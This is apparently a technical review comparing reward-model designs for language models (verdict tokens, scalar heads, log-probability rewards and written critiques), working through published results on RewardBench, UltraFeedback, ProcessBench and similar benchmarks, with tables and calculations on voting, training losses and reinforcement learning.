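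On UltraFeedback's held-out pairs, the three designs performed equally well. With enough labels, a single pass through the network captured whatever the critiques had contributed. Critiques gave a lead only on RewardBench, and mostly in its safety category, where the critique-then-verdict judge scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best model that wrote no critique. Safety makes up about a quarter of RewardBench, so a lead of at least 9.2 points there accounts for at least 2.3 points of the 3-point overall lead. In both chat categories and in reasoning, the verdict-only judge scored about the same as the critique-then-verdict judge.

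The UltraInteract results were quite different. On held-out pairs, the judge that wrote critiques scored 90.2%, against about 94% without critiques. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the critique-then-verdict judge scored 87.2%, while the verdict-only judge fell to 70.8%. Even the original Llama model, which had seen none of the labels, scored 76.6% when it wrote critiques. The scalar-head model chose the wrong answer more than half the time, probably because it had learned cues that go with correctness in UltraInteract but with errors in RewardBench.

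Outside the reasoning category, the original model with critiques was the most accurate at 78.0%, and the critique-then-verdict judge fell to 75.0%. Training on mathematics, code and logic had made that judge slightly less accurate in the other categories, but the judges that wrote no critiques lost far more accuracy there.

### The vote arithmetic

All the critique-then-verdict scores in the table use majority votes over 32 critiques. If a judge reaches the right verdict on a pair in 60% of its critiques, voting raises its accuracy on that pair to about 87%, counting ties as half. If only 40% of its critiques are right, voting lowers its accuracy to about 13%. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy only if the uncertain pairs on which the judge's critiques are usually right outnumber those on which they are usually wrong.

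Mahan and colleagues also took 32 votes from the verdict-only judge, but it gained almost nothing from them because every vote was drawn from the same probability.

The published results for one critique and for 32 make it possible to take the votes out. These are the figures after the third round of training:

| | One critique | 32 critiques | Gain from votes | Verdict-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
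| **UltraFeedback, held-out pairs** | 72.1% | 73.6% | 1.5 | 73–74% |
| **UltraFeedback, RewardBench** | 79.2% | 82.6% | 3.4 | 78.9% |
| **UltraInteract, held-out pairs** | 85.6% | 90.2% | 4.6 | about 94% |
| **UltraInteract, RewardBench** | 74.4% | 79.2% | 4.8 | not given |

The 81.9% that Mahan and colleagues highlight for UltraFeedback matches the second round, in which one critique scored 78.5%. They put the gain from votes on RewardBench at 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.5 points for that round. Either way, the votes are worth more than the 3-point lead over the verdict-only judge:

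$$81.9-3.8=78.1,\qquad 81.9-3.5=78.4,\qquad\text{verdict-only}=78.9.$$

After the third round, the judge that wrote one critique scored 0.3 points higher than the verdict-only judge. Each RewardBench score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so none of these small differences means much. Judges trained on UltraFeedback scored about the same on RewardBench with one written critique as with none.

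Most of the UltraInteract lead remains after the same subtraction. The critique-then-verdict judge was 16.4 points ahead of the verdict-only judge on the reasoning category, and voting added 4.8 points on RewardBench as a whole. If voting added the same amount on reasoning, the judge would score about 82% with a single critique and still lead by more than 11 points.

Votes may have helped more on reasoning than elsewhere, but probably not enough to account for the whole lead. The judge scored 87.2% on reasoning, 75.0% on the other categories and 79.2% overall, so reasoning seems to carry about a third of the weight in the total. If the overall gain of 4.8 points from votes had come entirely from reasoning, the gain in that category would have been 4.8 divided by 0.34, or about 14 points. With one critique, the judge would then score about 73% on reasoning, which is still above 70.8%.

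The figures for one critique may also be slightly lower than a single critique can achieve. Mahan and colleagues sampled critiques with considerable randomness, and some of the gain from voting may come from reducing the effect of that randomness. A single greedy critique, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, might have scored higher.

### Critiques from other models

Writing critiques did not guarantee accurate verdicts, even with 32 votes. The judge trained only to imitate its own successful critiques scored 67.4% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as the untrained model and well below the verdict-only judge. The DPO version, which was also trained on failed critiques, scored 73.9%. The two judges shared a base model, dataset and format, so adding the failed critiques made a difference of 6.5 points, more than twice the lead that critiques gave on RewardBench.

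Mahan and colleagues also tried rationale distillation, with GPT-4 as the teacher. A judge that learned only from GPT-4's critiques scored 62.6% on held-out pairs and 70.5% on RewardBench, worse than the untrained model on both. When GPT-4 supplied critiques for only the first round and the judge then learned from its own for two more, the scores rose to 71.7% and 78.3%. With Llama-3.1-70B as the first teacher, accuracy on RewardBench instead fell from 77.1% after the first round to 63.4% after the third, although it stayed near 70% on held-out pairs. A stronger teacher therefore did not reliably produce a better judge. The teacher in Zhang and colleagues' study did help, but it worked on school mathematics and was given a correct solution.

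In another variant, a model was told which answer had won and wrote an explanation of why it was better. The judge then learned to imitate these explanations. After three rounds, it matched the DPO version on held-out pairs from both datasets, scoring 73.2% on UltraFeedback and 90.8% on UltraInteract. It did much worse on RewardBench, scoring 69.5% after training on UltraFeedback and 58.2% after training on UltraInteract. Its RewardBench scores also fell with each round, so more training made the judge generalize less well.

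Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations were too unlike what the judge would have written itself, so on unfamiliar tasks it produces critiques that differ from those it trained on. But they also trained this judge with a learning rate 20 times higher than they used for their other judges, which can by itself make a model forget more of its earlier abilities.

Using 32 votes changed the RewardBench accuracy of the judge trained on UltraInteract by less than a tenth of a point. This would happen if nearly all its critiques of a given pair reached the same verdict. The judge may pick a winner from the answers alone and then write a justification, which is how the explanations in its training data were written. It would then behave much like a verdict-only judge, with high accuracy on familiar data and low accuracy elsewhere. Later training methods have improved on all these variants.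 For instance, *Think-RM* (Hong, 2025) found particularly strong gains from longer reasoning on benchmarks that demand a lot of it.

### Differences the experiments did not remove

Zhang and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the output layer better than Mahan and colleagues' does, because both of its verifiers saw one solution at a time and each was tuned separately. Mahan and colleagues compared a verdict-only judge that saw two answers together with a scalar-head model that scored one answer at a time. They also tested PairRM, which takes both answers together and returns a score, and the verdict-only judge beat it on RewardBench too. The chance to compare two answers directly is therefore unlikely to explain the verdict token's whole advantage. However, all three models were trained at the same learning rate, which may have hurt the scalar models' performance.

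Mahan and colleagues have the better design for measuring the effect of the critique, since their self-taught judge received no information beyond the labels. The main remaining problem is that they trained their judges with different losses. Their verdict-only judge learned by imitating the right label, while their best critique-then-verdict judge learned through DPO, which compares the judge with a reference model throughout training. This comparison may have helped the judge keep the general abilities of the original Llama model, which would be an advantage on RewardBench with or without a critique. A verdict-only judge trained with DPO would have shown how much of the 16-point lead in reasoning came from the loss.

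Neither group trained a critique-then-scalar model, so one cell of the two-by-two table is empty in both studies. The studies therefore can't show whether a verdict token still has an advantage over a scalar score once the judge has written a critique. Ankner and colleagues tested critiques with a scalar head in the same year, but they used different training data, so their accuracies can't be compared directly with those from the two studies.

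The two groups also did not give the verifiers equal computation. A developer who uses a scalar verifier avoids generating 32 critiques for every solution and can use that computation to generate more solutions. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2026) have since compared verifiers using equal computation. They found that scalar verifiers combined with self-consistency, which samples many solutions and favors the most common final answer, matched or outperformed generative verifiers.

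## Does a verdict token score better than a scalar head?

Without a critique, a verdict token has no consistent advantage over a scalar head. Zhang and colleagues found a small lead for the verdict token on school mathematics, while Mahan and colleagues found a tie on pairs similar to the training data. The two methods also nearly tied on LitBench, a benchmark of human preferences between short stories. Scalar heads become more accurate when they process a written critique before scoring, so a critique can help even without a verdict token.

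### A verdict token gives a linear score

In the softmax formula, $p(\text{Yes})$ and $p(\text{No})$ have the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels it, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}=(U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}})\cdot h.$$

The right-hand side is the vector $u=U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$ multiplied by the hidden state, which is what a scalar head computes. If Yes has a probability of 0.7 and No has 0.3, the score is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A pairwise judge that answers A or B works the same way, except that $u$ is $U_A-U_B$ and the hidden state depends on both responses being compared.

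Developers usually rank answers by $p(\text{Yes})$ instead of by these log-odds. After training, Yes and No share nearly all the probability, so $p(\text{Yes})=\sigma(u\cdot h)$ and both methods give the same ranking. An untrained chat model may put much of its probability on other words, and then the rankings can differ. Suppose one answer gets 0.45 for Yes and 0.05 for No, and another gets 0.60 and 0.40. The second answer ranks higher on $p(\text{Yes})$, but the first ranks higher on log-odds, by 2.20 to 0.41.

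A developer could copy $U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$ into a scalar head and append the same question to the input, and the model's scores would equal the judge's log-odds. Both heads can represent the same linear scores, so if one does better in an experiment, the cause must be its training or its input.

### What still differs

A scalar head usually starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless, whereas a verdict token starts with a direction that pretraining has already linked to the words "Yes" and "No". How much this helps depends on how well the model judges before reward training. Without a critique, the model Mahan and colleagues started from was hardly better than guessing. The advantage should also fade with more data, because a scalar head adds only a few thousand weights to a network with billions.

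A verdict-token model also differs in having a question in its prompt, which specifies what the network should work out before the final hidden state. A scalar-head model's score is usually read at the end of the answer, where pretraining prepared the network to predict the text that follows. Adding the question to the scalar-head model's input would remove this difference.

The training loss also tends to differ. When Yes and No share all the probability, training on these words is the same as binary cross-entropy on the linear score. Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, whereas cross-entropy also pushes the chosen answer's score above zero and the rejected one's below it. Suppose two good answers score 3 and 1, and the first is the chosen one. The Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.13, but the cross-entropy loss is 1.36, nearly all of it because the second answer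 is labelled No. Cross-entropy is therefore a good fit for mathematics, where a solution is either right or wrong, but a poor fit for chat preferences, where the rejected answer may be acceptable.

Finally, some judges see both answers together and others see one at a time. These four differences lead to different predictions:

| Difference | With a small training set | With a large training set |
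|---|---|---|
| **Starting direction** | Helps the verdict token if the untrained model judges better than chance | Little effect |
| **Question in the prompt** | Helps whichever model has it | Little effect |
| **Loss** | Bradley-Terry helps on preferences, cross-entropy on correctness | Same effect |
| **Both answers in the input** | Helps whichever model has them | Same effect |

Both verifiers in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same loss and number of answers, so those factors can't explain the verdict token's lead. The remaining possible explanations are the starting direction and the question. Both should matter less as training data grows, but the lead persisted, so either the training sets were too small for it to fade or part of it was due to chance.

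A scalar head can also score several answers together. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that handle images and video. They put all the candidate answers into one input and took a scalar score at the end of each. For comparison, they trained the same base models on the same 73,000 examples to score each answer separately. Scoring the answers together raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with Molmo2-4B and from 63.0% to 65.1% with Qwen3-VL-4B.

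With Qwen3-VL-4B, the benefit was 7 to 9 points in choosing the best of four answers, but accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks of image pairs. The loss also changed, to a softmax over the scores of all the candidates. For two answers, this is identical to Bradley-Terry loss, since $e^{r^+}/(e^{r^+}+e^{r^-})=\sigma(r^+-r^-)$, so the loss differed only for longer lists. Neither version used a verdict token. When a pairwise verdict-only judge beats a pointwise scalar-head model, the chance to compare answers may therefore explain some or all of its lead.

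Some scalar heads, including this one, have a small extra network layer and are not linear. Yang and colleagues found that a plain linear head reached 64.0% with Molmo2-4B, compared with 64.8% for the two-layer version. A verdict token's score is also linear in the hidden state, and this result suggests that it loses little accuracy by being linear.

### Scoring an answer by its own probability

The language-modeling head can also produce a reward without any verdict. The reward is then the score from the DPO loss, calculated on the answer itself:

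$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This model's reward uses the probability of every word in the answer, while a verdict-only judge's score is the probability of the word "Yes" after the answer. The two are easy to confuse because both are probabilities from the same head.

Razin and colleagues compared these log-probability models with scalar-head models, training both on the same data with the same Bradley-Terry loss. In a small controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed in a few fixed phrases, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers disagreed in others, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of model learned to rank these phrases perfectly. Razin and colleagues then reworded the answers, with endings such as "absolutely" and "nope". The scalar-head models still ranked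 every pair correctly, but the log-probability models got only about 2% right.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose every answer is a single token and training changes only the output matrix $U$. The softmax totals cancel again, and the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers is

$$\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)=(U_{y^+}-U_{y^-})\cdot h_x.$$

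Training on "yes" against "no" changes only the rows of $U$ for those two words. The rows for "absolutely" and "nope" don't change, so the model's accuracy at choosing the better of those two stays at 50%. Razin and colleagues prove this for any pair of answers that did not appear in training.

Longer answers can do worse than 50% because the probabilities of all possible next words must sum to one. Training that raises the probability of "yes" lowers that of alternatives such as "absolutely", and lowering the probability of "no" raises that of alternatives such as "nope". This puts the reworded answers in the wrong order.

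A scalar head has a single vector $u$ for all answers. With the network frozen, one training step on a pair changes the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a new prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot(h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}).$$

The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so training on "yes" also raises the score of "absolutely". A verdict-only judge has the same advantage because every example trains the same two rows of $U$, for Yes and No, whatever words the answer contains. Razin and colleagues repeated the test with verdict-only judges, which also ranked the reworded answers perfectly.

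A model can learn to judge answers through its language-modeling head without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues showed this when they tested whether log-probability models fail because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Their test problem was finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 small networks. The log-probability version distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the scalar version, but it produced no valid routes itself.

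### Verdict-only judges on the same data

In their appendices, Razin and colleagues also trained verdict-only judges on realistic data. They used six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each three times, either on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy.

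| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar-head model | Verdict-only judge | Log-probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| **UltraFeedback** | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| **UltraFeedback** | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| **RewardMATH** | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| **RewardMATH** | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
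| **RewardMATH** | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that verdict-only judges behave like scalar-head models, and the results broadly support them. After training on UltraFeedback, both designs handled rewording and translation better than log-probability models did, but were about 10 points worse than them on mathematics and code. Depending on wording therefore doesn't make log-probability models worse everywhere. The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues left out the reference model, so the reference model doesn't explain the difference.

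The scalar-head models and verdict-only judges differed in three rows. On held-out chat pairs, the scalar head was 3.8 points ahead. This would be expected from their training losses, which were Bradley-Terry for the scalar-head models and cross-entropy on Yes and No for the verdict-only judges. The pretrained meaning of "Yes" should have helped the verdict token most when there were only 2,000 training pairs, but any help was too small to close the gap.

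After training on RewardMATH, the scalar head scored 98.8% on RewardBench mathematics, a lead of 7.0 points. This score suggests that Mahan and colleagues' scalar-head model failed on RewardBench's reasoning category more because of its training data than because of an inherent weakness of scalar heads.

The verdict token did better when models trained on mathematics had to judge chat or code. On chat pairs, the verdict-only judges scored 53% to 55%, while the scalar-head models scored 47% to 49%, no better than guessing. On code, the verdict-only judges scored 64.5% and the scalar-head models 60.4%. RewardMATH contains no information about chat preferences, so the pretrained meaning of "Yes" may explain the few extra points on chat. The benefit there is minor, since the judges were still close to guessing.

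Averaging over 18 training runs makes these gaps look more certain than they are, because each test set had only 200 pairs. A lead of 3.8 points is about eight pairs. More training runs don't reduce the error from choosing these pairs, and neither do the reworded and translated sets, which reuse the same chat pairs.

The comparison changes the loss and the prompt as well as the head. Razin and colleagues used one learning rate for both designs, but this doesn't make their training equal. With a frozen network, a training step on a correct answer moves $U_{\text{Yes}}$ and $U_{\text{No}}$ in opposite directions by the same amount, so their difference moves twice as far as a scalar head would under the same loss. To test the head alone, a developer would put the same question in both inputs, train $(U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}})\cdot h$ and $u\cdot h$ with the same loss, and tune each learning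 rate separately.

### Scalar heads that process a critique

Ankner and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether critiques help a scalar head. They trained ordinary scalar-head models and critique-then-scalar models on the same preference pairs, starting from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, the answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the preference labels from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The researchers tuned the learning rate and length of training separately for each design and trained every model with two random seeds.

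Critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.84 points for the larger one. Both gains are several times the error expected from a test set of this size, and accuracy rose in all four categories. On ordinary chat and safety, the small model with critiques beat the large model without them. The gains were smaller in best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Answers selected with critiques beat a stronger model's answers more often than those selected without critiques did, by 1.84 percentage points for the small model and 0.89 for the large one.

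These gains don't depend on many votes. Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques added at most 0.70 points in RewardBench's reasoning category and nothing in the others.

The gains did depend on whose critiques the scalar head saw during training. The head normally trains on critiques the model has written itself. When Ankner and colleagues trained it on critiques by the 405-billion-parameter teacher instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the small model and 3.03 for the large one. Subtracting these losses from the original gains shows how much was left:

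$$\text{8B: }4.65-5.60=-0.95,\qquad\text{70B: }5.84-3.03=2.81.$$

When trained on the teacher's critiques, the small model scored about a point lower than a scalar-head model that wrote no critiques. In best-of-16 selection, both sizes scored below the ordinary scalar-head model, by 1.47 and 0.67 points. A head trained only on a strong teacher's critiques can learn to weight them heavily because they are usually right. In use, it gives the same weight to the model's own weaker critiques, including their mistakes.

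Some of the gain of 4.65 or 5.84 points may come from training on critiques rather than from having a critique as input. The teacher's critiques contained explanations that the ordinary scalar-head model never saw. The text loss that preserves the model's ability to write critiques can also preserve other general abilities as it learns to score. Ankner and colleagues mention an earlier design that uses a text loss on the chosen and rejected answers solely for this purpose, without critiques. They did not test a model that trains on critiques but scores without one, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the training.

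### Critiques from a separate model

A scalar-head model can use critiques written by other models. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had other language models criticize each answer and appended the critique to it, in both training and testing. The scalar-head model was never trained to write critiques, so no text loss could have helped it. The study used 5,000 preference pairs labeled by people and three starting models. LLaMA2-7B and Command-35B were base models, trained only to predict text, while Command R was a version of Command-35B already trained on many preferences.

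The best critiques came from GPT-4-Turbo. The table shows accuracy in the four RewardBench categories, first without critiques and then with them.

| Starting model | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA2-7B** | 20.1% → 24.5% | 64.3% → 70.0% | 60.0% → 62.7% | 54.5% → 75.0% |
| **Command-35B** | 24.9% → 38.3% | 69.3% → 79.6% | 60.0% → 68.8% | 71.8% → 85.3% |
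| **Command R** | 38.6% → 38.0% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 75.1% → 74.1% | 90.3% → 87.1% |

Adding critiques improved both base models in every category, most of all LLaMA2-7B in reasoning. Command R improved only on difficult chat and became slightly worse elsewhere. Critiques from weaker models did more harm, and those from LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered Command R's accuracy on reasoning from 90.3% to 74.5%. A critique seems to help a scalar head only if it contains information the network couldn't already infer from the answer.

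On ordinary chat, the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had learned to prefer the wrong answers there. The small training set caused this, since accuracy on ordinary chat reached about 91% with 10,000 pairs. Much of the improvement in the table is therefore over models with very little training.

Ye and colleagues trained models on up to 200,000 pairs, with critiques from Command R+, a larger relative of Command R. The critiques helped most with 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, but at 200,000 the models with and without them were about equally accurate. With critiques from GPT-4-Turbo, training on 5,000 pairs gave higher accuracy than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. A developer with few labels could save a lot of human work this way, but would have to pay for a GPT-4-Turbo critique of every answer the reward model scores.

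### Critiques based on human explanations

The reward model in *MM-RLHF* learned from people's written reasons for their rankings of answers about images and video. The main measure counted a question as correct only if the model ranked every pair of answers to it correctly. A plain scalar head scored about 50%. Training the model to write the human explanations before scoring added 5 points. When GPT-4o expanded these short explanations into fuller critiques, the gain over the plain head rose to 17 points. The longer critiques probably gave the model a better pattern to imitate, since GPT-4o was instructed not to add speculative content.

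When the scalar head received the human explanations at test time, it ranked about 90% of questions correctly. The people who wrote the explanations had also ranked the answers, so an explanation often reveals which answer they preferred, and perfect reasoning would not necessarily bring every judge to 90%. The result still shows that a scalar head can use a reliable critique well, and that most of the remaining errors came from the critiques the model wrote for itself.

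*MM-RLHF* trained its scoring head on the expanded human explanations instead of the model's own critiques, a choice that lowered accuracy for Ankner and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, because *MM-RLHF* has no version trained on self-written critiques, which might have gained even more than 17 points.

The test set had only 170 pairs, all from the same collection as the training data. Yang and colleagues later tested the finished model more widely. It was right on 85.0% of pairs from that collection, but scored 51.0% and 67.1% on two other benchmarks of image pairs. Skywork-VL-Reward, a scalar-head model of similar size that wrote no critiques, scored 69.0% and 74.2% on those benchmarks. These results suggest that much of the 17-point gain was specific to one kind of data. They don't show that critiques did harm, because the two models were trained on different data.

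### The choice of head after a critique

The log-odds formula also applies after a critique, with $h_{x,y,c}$ in place of $h_{x,y}$. Once a critique points out the error in Tim's cable problem, either head should be able to convert that into a low score, so the choice of head may matter even less than without a critique.

The training loss could still make a difference. In plain next-token prediction, the verdict contributes only a tiny share of the loss when the critique is long. Ankner and colleagues could avoid this by tuning the weight of the text loss relative to the score loss. A scalar head trained with Bradley-Terry loss also learns to rank two acceptable answers, whereas a judge trained to write Yes or No after each answer learns only to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, which is enough for mathematics but not for chat.

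Ye and colleagues come closest to comparing the two ways of scoring after a critique. They had Command R+ write a critique of each answer and then a score from 0 to 10 in text. On RewardBench's reasoning category, it gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 36.9% of pairs. A scalar head on Command-35B, given critiques from the same Command R+, did so in 81.4%. But the scalar head was trained on 5,000 labeled pairs, while Command R+ was not trained as a judge. Ties also counted as errors, which penalizes a judge with only eleven possible scores. A fair test would train a verdict token and a scalar head on the same critiques with the same loss.

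## How much depends on the way the judge was taught to reason?

A large part of the reported benefit of reasoning comes from the training method. One experiment used the same reinforcement learning to train judges with and without critiques. The training method accounted for about half of the gain with a 7-billion-parameter model and more than four fifths with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Most other studies use reinforcement learning only for the judge that writes critiques, so their gains combine the effects of training and reasoning.

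### Four ways to teach a critique

Let $q$ be a prompt with the answer or answers to be judged, $c$ a critique and $v^{*}$ the correct verdict. In rationale distillation, a teacher model writes a critique $\tilde c$ for each example, and the judge learns to predict the critique and then the verdict. Hong writes the loss as two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(\tilde c\mid q)-\log\pi(v^{*}\mid q,\tilde c).$$

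Teacher models make mistakes, so developers filter or repair their critiques. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the first critiques, about a quarter of which were wrong. They gave the wrong ones to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct answers, and o3 wrote new critiques supporting those answers. Their judge was therefore trained partly on arguments for answers that o3 had been given. The judge that Mahan and colleagues trained on such arguments generalized poorly.

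A judge can also train with the same loss on its own critiques that reached the right verdict. This needs no teacher, but the judge learns nothing from examples on which all its critiques reach the wrong verdict. It also learns little from critiques it was already likely to write.

Mahan and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which also uses the failed critiques, worked much better than imitation. But developers usually collect the critiques in advance, so the judge can't learn from mistakes it makes later in training until they collect a new batch.

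Outcome-reward reinforcement learning collects new critiques at every step. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The judge writes a group of critiques for one example, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for the right verdict or 0 for the wrong one. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive $A_i$ raises the probability of every token in critique $i$, and a negative one lowers it. If three of four critiques are right, $A_i$ is 0.58 for each of those three and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four reach the same verdict, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from that example.

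### How directly the label trains the judge

A verdict-only judge learns directly from the label. Suppose it chooses between two verdicts and gives the right one a probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the score that decides the verdict. If it trains on the loss $-\log p$, the gradient with respect to $z$ has size $1-p$. When the judge gives the right verdict only a 10% chance, this gradient is large, at 0.9, and all of it applies to the verdict score.

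In rationale distillation, almost all of the loss measures the critique's wording, and the judge learns little even from the verdict token. The teacher's critique has usually named the better answer before the verdict, so the judge may already give the right verdict a 99% chance, which leaves a gradient of 0.01 on that token's logit. The label mainly affects which critiques the developer keeps for training. A judge can lower its loss by copying the teacher's phrasing without getting better at finding errors.

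In use, the judge has to write its own critique, so its chance of reaching the right verdict is

$$P=\sum_{c}\pi(c\mid q)\,\pi(v^{*}\mid q,c).$$

Reinforcement learning increases $P$ directly, because a critique's reward depends on the verdict, whereas imitation affects $P$ only indirectly. However, every token in a critique gets the same $A_i$, whether it identified the error or was filler.

Without a critique, $P$ equals $p$, and reinforcement learning pushes the judge in the same direction as ordinary training on labels, differing only in strength. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and GRPO divides this by the standard deviation, which gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

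| Chance of the right verdict | Push from label training, $1-p$ | Average push from GRPO, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **50%** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **90%** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Label training concentrates on the examples the judge gets wrong, while GRPO treats the 10% and 90% cases alike. This gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to greatly improve a judge that writes no critique.

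### The same training with and without a critique

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, nevertheless found a large improvement. Their judges check a mathematical solution one step at a time. To label the steps, the researchers had a model complete each partial solution 16 times and measured how often it reached the right answer. A step counted as good if the success rate after it was above a set fraction of the rate before it. They started from 40,000 problems and trained judges from two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

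Xiong and colleagues tested the judges on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,500 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on faulty ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. They call their baseline "discriminative", but it outputs a plus or minus token, so it is a verdict-only judge and not a scalar-head model.

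| Judge | Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict-only** | Labels | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| **Verdict-only** | Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| **Critique-then-verdict** | Imitating its own correct critiques | 23.1 | not tested |
| **Critique-then-verdict** | Reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

The verdict-only judge did stop reasoning during reinforcement learning. A penalty for breaking the required format taught it, in fewer than 20 training steps, to give only a verdict.

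If the only results were for the first and last rows, critiques would seem to add 12.1 points for the small model and 24.8 for the large one. The second row splits each gap in two:

$$\text{1.5B: }12.1=\underbrace{10.2}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{1.9}_{\text{critique}},\qquad\text{7B: }24.8=\underbrace{12.2}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{12.6}_{\text{critique}}.$$

For the small model, critiques contribute so little that retraining with another random seed might erase their effect. The training method also determined whether critiques helped at all. The small judge trained to imitate its own critiques scored a point below the verdict-only judge trained on labels, and its training loss had leveled off early.

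Xiong and colleagues attribute the larger benefit at 7 billion parameters to the base model's stronger reasoning. The larger model solves 73.3% of MATH-500 problems on average, and the smaller one 44.7%. A model that often can't solve a problem may gain little from writing out a check of someone else's solution.

The improvement in the verdict-only judge may come more from the data than from reinforcement learning itself. Good steps outnumber bad ones, so a judge can earn high rewards by approving nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues discarded surplus good steps before reinforcement learning, but they don't describe doing so for label training. Without this balancing, the 7-billion-parameter judge that wrote critiques fell from 60.5 to 47.9, the same drop as removing the critiques caused. The label-trained judge also saw each solution as a running conversation, with a verdict after every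 step. Whatever the causes, the 10 to 12 points in the method's share did not come from written reasoning.

The judges differed much less in practical use. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a solution step by step and tried again whenever the judge rejected a step, up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was 57.4% without a judge, 61.3% with the judge that was trained on labels and gave only a verdict, and 63.3% with the judge that was trained by reinforcement learning and wrote critiques.

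### Judges taught by a stronger model

Chen and colleagues compared training methods on a wider range of tasks, using about 72,000 preference pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. They first trained their judge to imitate 8,700 teacher critiques, then trained it on the remaining pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They prompted it to solve reasoning problems itself before judging the answers, and to write weighted criteria for chat.

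The comparison judges trained only on labels and gave verdicts without critiques. All the judges in the table started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios.

| Training | Critique in use | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels, 9,000 pairs** | No | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| **Teacher critiques, 9,000 pairs** | Yes | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
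| **Labels, all pairs** | No | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| **Teacher critiques, then labels, all pairs** | No | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| **Teacher critiques, then reinforcement learning, all pairs** | Yes | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The full method beat label training by 3.8 points on average, but by only half a point on RewardBench. With 9,000 pairs, the critique-writing judge already led by 2.6 points. Both judges in that comparison learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning can't explain the lead. The teachers' critiques might explain it, because they contained far more information than the labels did.

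Ankner and colleagues left open whether training on critiques helps a judge that doesn't write them when scoring. The judge in the fourth row, which was trained this way, scored only 0.4 points higher than one that had never seen a critique. The later training on labels may have erased some of what it learned from the critiques, but the result suggests that most of the benefit depends on writing the critique.

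Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but their RewardBench results support this only weakly. The original model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning without teacher critiques raised this to 89.5%. Better prompts brought it to 90.8%, and adding teacher critiques brought it to 91.4%. The verdict-only judge trained on labels scored 90.9%, at least as well as every critique-writing judge trained without a teacher.

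*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that the teacher matters more. In that study, a stronger judge's verdicts served as the ground truth. Reinforcement learning on those verdicts alone did not produce a good reasoning judge. The judge being trained also needed access to the stronger judge's reasoning.

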